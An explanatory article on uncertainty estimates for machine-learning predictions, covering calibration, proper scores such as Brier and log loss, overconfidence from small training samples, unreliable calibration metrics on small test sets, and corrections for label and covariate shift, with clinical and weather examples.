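# Uncertainty estimates for AI predictions when training data are few or differ from the data in use

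## What it means for a prediction to carry its own uncertainty

Uncertainty estimation in machine learning means attaching to each prediction a measure of how far to trust it. A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets from examples. A hospital might supply the records of past patients, each with a note of whether the patient came back within 30 days, and then use the model to predict whether someone leaving today will return. If the prediction is "will return, with probability 80%", the probability is a second claim, which can be wrong even if the patient does return.

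Overall accuracy is no substitute for that second claim. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case. She cannot learn this from the test's average reliability.

### Training, calibration and test sets

Developers usually divide their labelled examples, the cases whose true outcome they know, into three sets. They fit the model on the training set, using an algorithm that adjusts the parameters until the predictions closely match the known outcomes. The model may have memorised some of those outcomes, so high confidence on the training set is weak evidence that it will be right on new cases. Developers therefore compare the model's confidence with the actual outcomes on a separate calibration set, and adjust the confidence without refitting the model. If predictions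 made with 90% confidence come true only 75% of the time on that set, a correction can lower the 90% towards 75%. Developers use the test set last, and only to measure performance. Tuning the model on the test set would make that measurement unreliable, because the model would have adapted to those cases too.

The definitions in the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, similarly separate training data, validation data (for tuning settings that are not learned in training) and testing data (for an independent evaluation). A calibration set is closest to the Act's validation data. Setting one aside is a problem when labelled examples are few, because it leaves fewer for training.

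A model can express uncertainty in several forms. A yes/no question needs only one probability. For a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, a model can give a prediction interval, say 14 to 19 degrees with 90% probability. When the answer is one of many labels, it can give a prediction set, such as "pneumonia or bronchitis", with a stated probability that the set contains the correct label. A larger set means more uncertainty. A full predictive distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, so a user can derive any interval or set from it.

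### Coins and Swahili

Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain the standard division of uncertainty by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word. Uncertainty about the word is called epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge, and more relevant data would reduce it. The coin toss has aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome and would remain even with more training data.

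A single probability may not show which kind of uncertainty is present. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote an example from Meelis Kull and Peter Flach, in which a weather forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% with little data behind the estimate. The difference may not matter if the forecaster must act at once, but it matters a great deal if the forecaster can decline to answer or collect more data. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, Simeone and Romano (2025) treat a shortage of training data as fundamentally a source of epistemic uncertainty.

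Epistemic uncertainty has several sources, and they need different remedies. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) list four in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. The training set is only one of many possible samples. The chosen family of models may be unable to express the truth. The model may also be applied to cases outside the domain where its training data are informative. Collecting more examples of the same kind mainly reduces the uncertainty from sampling. It does not help when the model family cannot fit the truth, and it helps little with cases from outside the domain.

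The coin example makes the division look cleaner than it is. Someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the toss better than chance, so *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty can be told apart only within a given model of the situation. Haußmann and colleagues accept this for dice but make an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, which standard theory treats as random by physical law. Researchers also disagree about how to define epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, finds that some definitions are based on how much plausible models disagree and others on how many plausible models remain. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same case.

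*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) raises a sharper objection. It proves that some uncertainty that is not aleatoric remains no matter how much data ordinary use provides, although one observation of a different kind would remove it. For example, if doctors never prescribe a drug to patients with a certain gene, collecting more of their records will never show how such patients react to it, but a trial would. The usual definition still holds in a sense, if it emphasizes that the additional data must be "relevant".

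Which data are relevant depends on how the cases in use differ from those in training. Such a difference is called distribution shift, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines its three textbook forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency while the relation between input and outcome stays the same, as when a hospital starts admitting older patients but the risk at each age stays the same. In label shift (the paper's term is prior probability shift), the outcomes change in frequency while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same, as when flu becomes more common but its symptoms do not change. In concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes, as when a new treatment lowers the risk of patients whose records look like those of earlier patients.

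### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases it gives a probability of 80% turn out true. It is overconfident when its probabilities are more extreme than the results justify or its intervals are too narrow.

Coverage, the corresponding check for intervals and sets, is the share of cases in which the interval or set contains the true answer. For 90% intervals, it should be about 90%. Haußmann and colleagues note that a model can have correct coverage at one level, say 95%, and still be miscalibrated at others.

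Sharpness describes how narrow the intervals are, or how decisive the probabilities. Forecasts that are sharp but not calibrated are overconfident. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain that sharpness depends on the forecasts alone, whereas calibration depends on forecasts and outcomes together. They want forecasts to be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration.

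### Scores for probabilities

A score turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The scores below all count errors, so lower is better. The important property is propriety: a scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier, in 1950, with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. For n yes/no cases, with stated probability pᵢ and outcome yᵢ (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), it is

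Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A forecaster gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected Brier score by stating the true probability of an event. For a true probability q and a stated probability p, *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives the expected score as p² − 2pq + q, which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from the randomness of the event, and no forecaster can remove it. The second is the penalty for stating a wrong probability, and it is zero only when p = q. An error of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected score, so the Brier score penalises small errors lightly.

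Log loss is harsher on confident mistakes. It is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happened:

Log loss = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calculates that a 99% forecast for an event that does not happen receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under log loss. At 99.9%, the Brier penalty barely changes, because it cannot exceed 1, but the log loss rises to 6.9. At 100%, the log loss is infinite. Published Brier scores are not always directly comparable, because some papers, including *RCProb* (2026), add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the figure.

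The continuous ranked probability score is the usual way to score a predicted distribution over a number. It is the Brier score for the probability that the outcome falls below a threshold, integrated over all possible thresholds.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The evaluator sorts the cases into bins by stated probability, for instance 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. Bin b holds n_b cases, with average stated probability p̄_b and event frequency ȳ_b:

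ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |ȳ_b − p̄_b|, summed over the bins

When there are many labels, evaluators commonly compare the model's confidence in its top label with how often that label is correct. A low expected calibration error (ECE) shows only that the model's probabilities match observed frequencies.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is also unreliable. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that opposite errors inside one bin can cancel. If half the cases in a bin carry 62% confidence and come true 72% of the time, while the other half carry 78% and come true 68% of the time, both averages are 70% and the measured error is zero. The ECE also depends on the number of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and found that the values with 10 bins and with 20 differed by up to about 13%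 in relative terms. The model's stated confidence clusters at a few round values such as 95 and 100, so moving a bin's edge slightly can shift many cases into a different bin.

Small test sets make this worse. A model of fixed quality gets a higher ECE when tested on fewer cases, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) found that with little data, a perfectly calibrated model can score worse than a mediocre one. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that, without assumptions, no estimator of the squared version of the error can be guaranteed accurate from a finite sample.

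### The interval score

For intervals, counting coverage is not enough, because a forecaster can reach 95% with intervals that are absurdly wide most of the time. The interval score, or Winkler score, charges for width and for misses together. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α:

Interval score = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y falls below l, or + (2/α)(y − u) if y falls above u

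For a 95% interval, α is 0.05 and the multiplier is 40. An interval of 10 to 20 degrees scores 10, its width, if it contains the temperature. If the temperature is 21, one degree outside the interval, the score is 10 + 40 = 50. Lower scores are better, so intervals do well under this rule when they are narrow where the outcome is predictable and wide where it is not.

Gneiting and Raftery tested this on an artificial series in which the size of the random jumps depends on the current value. They issued 100,000 forecasts with each of three kinds of 95% interval. (They write the score as a reward, with a minus sign; the table reverses it.)

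| 95% interval | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the true spread at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same interval at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Built for the smallest average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The three intervals have indistinguishable coverage. The narrowest looks best on width because it shrinks to a single point exactly when the next value is hardest to predict, a flaw that the interval score reveals.

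### Two calibrated forecasters

The same problem can arise with probabilities. Suppose it rains on five days out of ten. Forecaster A gives an 80% chance of rain on five of the days, and it rains on four of them. On the other five, A gives a 20% chance, and it rains on one. Forecaster B says 50% every day, which is the base rate, or the overall frequency of rain. Both are perfectly calibrated on these ten days. Forecaster C divides the days exactly as A does but says 99% instead of 80% and 1% instead of 20%.

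| | A: 80% or 20% | B: always 50% | C: 99% or 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Log loss | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.93 |

An organiser who uses A's forecast to cancel outdoor events on the 80% days is right four times in five. B's forecast gives no reason to treat one day differently from another. A and B have the same calibration error, but they differ on both proper scores.

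*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) compares a similar pair of rain forecasters by splitting the Brier score into two parts that add up to the whole. The calibration part is the squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency that followed, and the refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases with the same forecast. A and B both have a calibration part of zero, but A's refinement part is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and B's is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. C has the same refinement part as A, because C sorts the days equally well, but has a calibration part of 0.036 because its labels are wrong. Relabelling C's forecasts would remove that 0.036, but it can't improve B's score because B has not sorted the days at all.

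A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Hart cite a 1998 theorem by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showing that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the weather does. Calibration alone therefore cannot separate expertise from uninformative procedures, according to *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026).

C beats B on the Brier score but loses to B on log loss, which heavily penalizes C's two confident misses in ten. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score should depend on how much harm a confident error would do. Accuracy does not reveal C's overconfidence, because with a cut-off at 50%, A and C are both right on eight days of ten.

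Ten days are too few to establish calibration in practice. If the real chance of rain were only 60% on the five days when A forecast 80%, it would still rain on exactly four of them about a quarter of the time.

The base rate also gives a baseline for Brier scores. Forecasters who always state it score ȳ(1 − ȳ), where ȳ is the event's frequency. The Brier skill score, which *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses for weather events, is 1 minus the ratio of a forecaster's Brier score to that baseline, so always stating the base rate earns a skill of zero. A's skill is 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. Raw Brier scores are not comparable between datasets because they depend partly on how predictable the outcomes are, so a low score does not prove calibration. In Hoessly's simulations, perfect probabilities scored about 0.168 in one population, while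 probabilities that were 0.1 too high scored 0.064 in another where outcomes were easier to predict.

### Good on average, wrong for a group

Calibration is an average over cases, so errors in different groups can cancel, just as they do inside a bin. *Same Hospital, Different Outcome*, a study of stroke patients in northern Israel, fitted a model of death in hospital from age, sex, stroke severity and a marker of inflammation. The model predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients, where 31 occurred, and 15.6 among Arab patients, where 10 occurred. The predicted and actual totals were both 41, even though the model predicted too few deaths in one group and too many in the other. The evidence is thin because the study had only 487 patients and the gap between the groups barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048).

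Larger samples do not remove the problem. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* evaluates PREVENT, a set of equations for the risk of heart disease, in 2.5 million US veterans. Overall calibration was good, with a slope of 1.09 where 1 is ideal, but among non-Hispanic Black veterans the slope was 1.29 and the equations underestimated risk. Recalibration only partly corrected this.

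Coverage has the same weakness. If 900 of 1,000 patients belong to a common group with 95% coverage and 100 to a rare group with 45%, the intervals contain the true value for 855 + 45 = 900 patients. This meets the 90% target, even though the intervals are wrong for 55 of the 100 patients in the rare group. Haußmann and colleagues note that correct coverage for every kind of input (conditional coverage), a stronger requirement, is impossible to guarantee in general without assumptions about the data.

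Multicalibration is a middle course that requires calibration within many subgroups at once. In their paper on *MCGrad*, a method from Meta, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) argue that industry has made little use of earlier versions because they require users to specify the subgroups in advance, do not scale, or can reduce performance on other measures.

The subgroups are hardest to name when nobody has collected the neglected cases yet. Calibration is measured on a test set, where most cases are familiar. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tried six methods on three artificial datasets. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test sets, but none of the four based on neural networks consistently became less certain far from the training data.

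## Why few training examples make predictions unstable and overconfident

A training set is only one of many samples that could have been collected. If a hospital had collected its records in different months, it would have had different patients, and the same algorithm would have produced a different model, with a different predicted risk for any one person. With a million records, the predictions would barely change, but with a hundred, they can change by more than the real differences in risk between patients.

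Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, examine the stability of predictions, meaning how much they would differ if the developers had used another sample of the same size from the same population. They simulated an outcome that depends on only one predictor, added ten variables that were pure noise, and fitted lasso logistic regression, a common type of model, to samples of 50, 100, 385, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 people. For each sample, they calculated the range of plausible risks for nine individuals whose true risks ran from 0.1 to 0.9. In the smaller samples, the range for one person often stretched from 0 to 1. Predictions are also less stable when developers try more candidate predictors, or when the predictors are only weakly related to the outcome.

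Users seldom see how uncertain a prediction is, because most clinical models give only a single number. CRASH, a calculator for patients with brain injuries, also gives an interval. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval of 47.7% to 69.3%.

### How fast the instability shrinks

Logistic regression is the standard model for yes/no outcomes. It multiplies each of a patient's predictor values by a coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability p with an S-shaped curve. The total is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, 2.2 to 90%, and 4.6 to 99%.

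Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, use a standard approximation for how much a person's log-odds would vary from one training set to another:

Variance of the log-odds = (1/n) × x I⁻¹ xᵀ

Here n is the number of training cases, x lists the person's predictor values, and I is a matrix that measures how much information an average case provides about the coefficients. Four times as many cases make the interval half as wide on the log-odds scale, because of the 1/n. The interval also depends on x, so people with unusual combinations of predictor values get wider intervals.

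They applied the formula to a model that predicts acute kidney injury in intensive care from nine measurements. An existing dataset had 20,413 patients, but an earlier rule for the minimum sample size, which aims at good performance on average, required only 511. With 511 patients, the 95% interval around a person's risk would be 0.17 wide on average and 0.81 at worst. With 20,413, it would be 0.027 wide on average and 0.17 at worst. Forty times as many patients therefore make the average interval about 6.3 times narrower, which is the square root of forty. For someone with a true risk of 0.2, the typical interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.4 with 511 patients, and the formula implies roughly 0.18 to 0.22 with the full dataset.

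Some groups have much wider intervals than the overall average. When Riley and colleagues added ethnicity to the kidney model and assumed 795 patients, the new recommended minimum, the average interval was 0.13 wide for White patients and 0.35 for Asian patients, who made up 2% of the records, or about 16 people in a sample of that size. Leaving ethnicity out made the widths about equal, but a model without it may distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients less well. For a second model, of foot ulcers in people with diabetes, 453 participants would meet the earlier rule, but narrowing every individual's interval to a width of 0.1 would take 9,126.

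These figures are probably too optimistic because the formula includes only sampling error. It assumes that the logistic equation is correct and that the developers already know which predictors to use.

### How fitting pushes probabilities to extremes

Instability alone would make some predictions overconfident and others underconfident. The overall tendency toward overconfidence comes from how an algorithm fits the model.

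Suppose a hospital has records of only six patients. The three over 70 were all readmitted within 30 days, and the three under 70 were not. A logistic regression on age puts the boundary at 70, and its coefficient sets how steeply the predicted risk rises around that age. For an 80-year-old, a coefficient of 1 per decade gives a 73% risk, 5 gives 99.3%, and 10 gives 99.995%. Every patient is on the correct side of the boundary, so each increase in the coefficient brings the predictions closer to the recorded outcomes and lowers the log loss. No finite value is best, so fitting pushes the coefficient toward infinity. The predicted risk then approaches a step from 0% to 100% at age 70, even though the data cover only six patients.

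Statisticians call data separable when some combination of the predictors perfectly divides the cases with one outcome from the cases with the other. Separation by chance becomes more likely with more predictors, because the algorithm can combine them in more ways. Once the predictors outnumber the cases, some combination will almost always separate the two outcomes, even if every predictor is noise.

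Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, calculated how many training cases are needed to avoid separability for one kind of artificial data. In an example with noisy outcomes, the training set was separable whenever it had fewer than about 2.4 cases per predictor. Below that point, nearly all the fitted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. A few cases lie close enough to the boundary to get a probability such as 75%, but their true probability is 50%, so the prediction is 25 points too high.

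### Overconfidence with more cases than parameters

One might expect the problem to disappear once cases greatly outnumber parameters. Many researchers have blamed overconfidence on models so large that they can memorise the training set, such as an image classifier with an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that size is not the only cause. They gave logistic regression every advantage: a logistic equation really does generate the outcomes, the inputs follow a normal distribution, and there are many more cases (n) than predictors (d). Even so, for every stated probability p above 50%, the event happens less often than p. When d/n is small, the gap is

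p − (actual frequency among cases given p) ≈ C_p × d/n

where C_p is a positive number that depends on p. Stated probabilities below 50% are too low by the same reasoning. Doubling the number of cases roughly halves the gap, but if the number of predictors doubles as well, nothing improves.

The gap has two parts. First, the fitted coefficients reflect chance patterns in the sample as well as real relationships, which makes the model's log-odds too large. Matching reality would require multiplying them by a factor below 1. If the factor were 0.8, for example, a stated 90% (log-odds of 2.2) would correspond to log-odds of 1.76, or 85%. Second, the chance patterns add random error to each person's log-odds. Near the top of the S-shaped curve, an upward error adds less probability than an equal downward error removes, so this lowers the actual frequency further.

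In simulations with 100 predictors and 400 to 10,000 cases, the results almost exactly matched the theory, and overconfidence was greatest with the fewest cases. Bai and colleagues also found overconfidence in logistic regression on 25,000 small photographs, where the inputs do not follow a normal distribution.

The theorem applies only when cases and predictors grow in proportion. If the number of predictors stays fixed as cases accumulate, classical theory gives an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of cases and is about as likely to produce underconfidence as overconfidence. This suggests that a model with three predictors suffers mainly from instability, while one with hundreds also has a systematic bias. Overconfidence also depends on the type of model. Bai and colleagues constructed an alternative to the logistic curve that produces slight underconfidence, but only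 for stated probabilities between 50% and 51%.

The theorem also applies only to fitting without a penalty. In practice, developers usually add a penalty for large coefficients, which stops them from growing without limit. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients, and the lasso penalises their absolute sizes, which sets some of them to zero. Clarté and colleagues found that a well-chosen penalty reduces overconfidence, while too strong a penalty makes the model underconfident. Developers can easily choose the wrong penalty if they look only at accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, with ten cases per predictor, unpenalised logistic regression was clearly overconfident, yet it misclassified 17.4% of cases, compared with 17.3% for the best possible method.

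### What the patient numbers look like

Developers have to set the strength of the penalty from the same small sample, so they can get that wrong too. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, measured the effect for pre-eclampsia, a disorder of pregnancy marked by high blood pressure. They generated outcomes for synthetic patients from an equation with nine predictors, which they treated as the truth. They then drew 1,000 training sets of each size, fitted several kinds of model to each set, and tested every model on 100,000 other synthetic patients.

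The main measure of calibration was the calibration slope, the factor by which the model's log-odds should be multiplied to best match the actual log-odds. The ideal slope is 1. The model's probabilities are too extreme if the slope is below 1 and not extreme enough if it is above 1. The ranges in the table cover 95% of the 1,000 training sets. The larger size, 456 patients, is the minimum under the earlier rule.

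| Method | Slope with 75 patients: mean (range) | Slope with 456 patients: mean (range) | Chance of a slope of 0.9–1.1 with 456 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.45 (0.17–0.83) | 0.89 (0.69–1.14) | 0.36 |
| Ordinary ridge | 1.80 (0.34–7.15) | 1.10 (0.82–1.50) | 0.45 |
| Bayesian ridge | 1.27 (0.35–4.02) | 1.00 (0.74–1.35) | 0.50 |
| Lasso | 0.95 (0–3.18) | 0.99 (0.76–1.33) | 0.53 |
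| Random forest, shallow trees | 0.97 (0.60–1.42) | 1.63 (1.26–2.09) | 0 |
| Random forest, deep trees | 0.56 (0.33–0.75) | 0.62 (0.54–0.71) | 0 |

(The running text of the paper gives 0.70 for Bayesian ridge. In its table of results, 0.70 is the chance of a slope in a wider band, 0.85 to 1.15.)

Without a penalty, a model trained on 75 patients is almost certain to be overconfident. The penalties remove most of that bias on average across a thousand training sets, but a developer has only one. The lasso's mean slope was nearly ideal at 0.95, but individual training sets of 75 patients gave slopes from 0 to 3.18. Bayesian ridge, which averages over many plausible penalties and coefficients, has the same problem. Riley and colleagues estimate that it would need about 1,000 patients for a 90% chance of a slope within even the wider band.

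A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which is a series of yes/no questions about the patient. At 456 patients, the forest of shallow trees in the table gives probabilities that are too moderate, and the forest of deep trees gives probabilities that are too extreme. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forests because a logistic equation generated the outcomes. *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques* (Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues, 2025) removed this disadvantage by using each method in turn to generate the outcomes, in simulations based on two large datasets of heart patients. To reach a target for average error, boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, needed two to three times the sample size recommended for logistic regression, even when boosting had generated the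 outcomes. Random forests missed the target even with 12 times the recommended size.

### Equally good models that disagree about individuals

Models can disagree about an individual's risk even when data are ample. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) used the same six predictors to fit five kinds of model to the records of 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. The recommended minimum was only 266 patients. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with a clot than to a random patient without one, and all five models had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84. Yet one patient's predicted risk was 3% under the random forest, 36% under logistic regression and 37% under a neural network.

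Part of this spread comes from miscalibration, since the random forest overestimated risks and the support vector machine underestimated them. But the better-calibrated models also disagreed. For another patient, logistic regression estimated a risk of 1.1% and ridge regression 2.8%, on either side of the 2% threshold the study used to classify patients. The AUC does not reflect such differences because it depends only on how a model ranks patients.

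D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give a general account of how this can happen. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source. For example, if every patient in the training set with a fever also has a fast pulse, models that rely on fever, pulse or a mix of both will fit equally well. These models will give different answers for a patient who has a fever and a normal pulse, and the data provide no reason to prefer one of them.

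D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a mismatch between training and use. As an example of a mismatch, they cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so any model that fitted those data as well as possible would have had the same flaw. With underspecification, the flaws vary from one model to the next. They trained models that were identical except for the random seed, the number that fixes the chance steps in training. The models had matching scores on ordinary test sets but behaved differently on stress tests, which use altered or specially selected inputs. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

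The thrombosis study is a looser example, because it changed the method as well. In both cases, though, a user who sees only one model's probability can't tell what other models that fit equally well would predict. With fewer training cases, more of these models fit the data, so their disagreement tends to grow. Accounting for this disagreement can also change the estimate itself. Riley and colleagues describe a case in which the change was enough to reverse a decision about a prostate biopsy. More data will reduce the disagreement only if they include cases for which the models give different predictions, such as patients with a fever and a normal pulse.

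### Small test sets hide the problem

Where training examples are scarce, test examples usually are too. If a model answers a share p of N independent test questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

The standard error for 80% accuracy on 100 cases is 4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 points, each way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Narrowing the interval to 2 points each way would take more than 1,500 cases. If a second model scores 70% on a different 100 cases, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 12 points each way, more than the 10-point difference itself. Testing both models on the same cases and analysing the results in pairs can narrow this interval.

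Even this error bar is too short for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* by simulating language-model evaluations in which they knew each model's true accuracy. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples.) With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. When a model answers every question correctly, even if there are only 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's accuracy were certain to be 100%.

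Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval contains all the true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with the observed score. The Bayesian interval is calculated by treating every accuracy as equally likely at first, then updating on the results. For a score of 20 out of 20, both run from about 84% to 100%. Neither accounts for related questions, such as several about one passage of text, which carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

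Tests for the most advanced AI models are often small because difficult questions with reliable answers are expensive to produce. In early 2025, Bowyer and colleagues gave as examples the AIME mathematics test, with 15 problems, and LiveBench, with an average of 55 questions per task. FrontierMath had about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

Calibration is harder to measure than accuracy because the evaluator has to divide the same cases among several bins, leaving fewer in each. In a small test set, chance moves each bin's observed frequency a little above or below the stated probability. Expected calibration error (ECE) adds up the sizes of these gaps, so they don't cancel and ECE is biased upward. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that ECE is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model.

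If a perfectly calibrated model states probabilities of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, with equal numbers of cases at each, its measured ECE averages about 0.10 on 100 test cases and about 0.01 on 10,000. A measured ECE of 0.10 on 100 cases is therefore no evidence of miscalibration.

Evaluators can partly correct for this by estimating the gap that chance alone would produce and subtracting it. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, tests based on the uncorrected figure reject well-calibrated models too often, while the corrected figure can be slightly negative. *V-ECE* instead proposes estimating the error by fitting a correction to the model's probabilities and measuring how much it improves them on separate cases. A poor correction can only make this estimate too small, which is the opposite bias. The correction is likely to be poor when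 there are few cases, which is also a problem for developers who use a small calibration set to repair a model's confidence.

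## Why a change between training data and use breaks accuracy and confidence

More training data solves the problems of small samples only for cases like those in the training set. A model trained on a million records from one hospital can still perform poorly at another. How it fails and what can fix it depend on which part of the data has changed.

Write x for the inputs, such as a patient's record, and y for the outcome. The frequency of each combination of inputs and outcome splits in two ways:

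p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x) = p(y) × p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how common each input is, p(y) is how common each outcome is, and p(y|x) is the probability of an outcome given the inputs, which a model tries to learn. In this notation, the three forms of distribution shift defined earlier are:

- Covariate shift: p_use(x) ≠ p_train(x), but p_use(y|x) = p_train(y|x)
- Label shift: p_use(y) ≠ p_train(y), but p_use(x|y) = p_train(x|y)
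- Concept shift: p_use(y|x) ≠ p_train(y|x)

Label shift usually also changes p(y|x), but that change can be calculated with Bayes' rule. Concept shift here means a change in p(y|x) that cannot be calculated from any such rule.

### Label shift: one test at two prevalences

Suppose a test detects a disease in 90% of the people who have it (its sensitivity) and gives a false positive in 10% of those who do not. At a specialist clinic, 100 of 1,000 visitors have the disease. The test is positive for 90 of them and for 90 of the 900 visitors without the disease, so a visitor who tests positive has a 50% chance of having it.

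In the general population, only 10 people in 1,000 have the disease. The test detects 9 of them and gives 99 false positives among the 990 healthy people, so the chance of disease after a positive result is 9/108, or about 8%. A model trained at the clinic would still give 50%, which is right for the clinic but badly overconfident where the disease is this rare.

Accuracy gives no hint of this. The test classifies 900 of 1,000 people correctly in both places.

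Bayes' rule supplies the correction, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of disease after a positive result are the odds before the test multiplied by 0.9/0.1 = 9. That factor is the same in both places because p(x|y) has not changed. At the clinic the odds are 1/9 × 9 = 1, or 50%. In the general population they are 1/99 × 9 = 1/11, or 8.3%. To correct the clinic's model, one can therefore multiply its odds by the new prior odds over the old ones, (1/99)/(1/9) = 1/11. The same factor works for a negative result, where it lowers the probability of disease from 1.2% to 0.11%. For any number of outcomes, the rule is

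p_use(y|x) ∝ p_train(y|x) × p_use(y)/p_train(y)

followed by rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The correction works only if the model was originally calibrated and we have the new prevalence, which we can estimate from unlabelled data. If a share π of people have the disease, the share who test positive is r = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), so π = (r − 0.1)/0.8. If 108 of 1,000 people test positive, the estimate of π is 1%. But its standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, which is larger than the prevalence itself, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 150,000 people.

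The method also assumes that p(x|y) stays the same, as do *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) and similar work. The method would fail here if patients in the general population had earlier-stage disease, which the test detects less often.

### Covariate shift and importance weights

A model that had learned p(y|x) exactly would stay calibrated under covariate shift, because the correct probability for each input stays the same. Its accuracy could still fall if more of the new cases were hard to predict. Real models only approximate p(y|x), and the approximation tends to be worst for inputs that were rare in training. If those inputs become common in use, calibration gets worse too.

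Importance weighting uses the old labelled cases to estimate performance on the new mix. For any measure of loss L(x, y), such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer:

average loss in use = Σ p_use(x) p_use(y|x) L(x, y)
= Σ p_train(x) p_train(y|x) × [p_use(x)/p_train(x)] × L(x, y)

We get the second line by multiplying and dividing by p_train(x) and replacing p_use(y|x) with p_train(y|x), since the two are equal under the covariate-shift assumption. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight, w(x).

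Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients are under 70, and its model misclassifies 10% of these younger patients and 30% of the older ones. The overall error is 14%. At a second hospital, half the patients are under 70, so younger cases from the first hospital get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and older ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted error is 0.8 × 0.625 × 10% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 30% = 20%, which is correct for the second hospital. Developers can also use the weights to refit or recalibrate the model, and weighted conformal prediction uses them to adjust prediction intervals.

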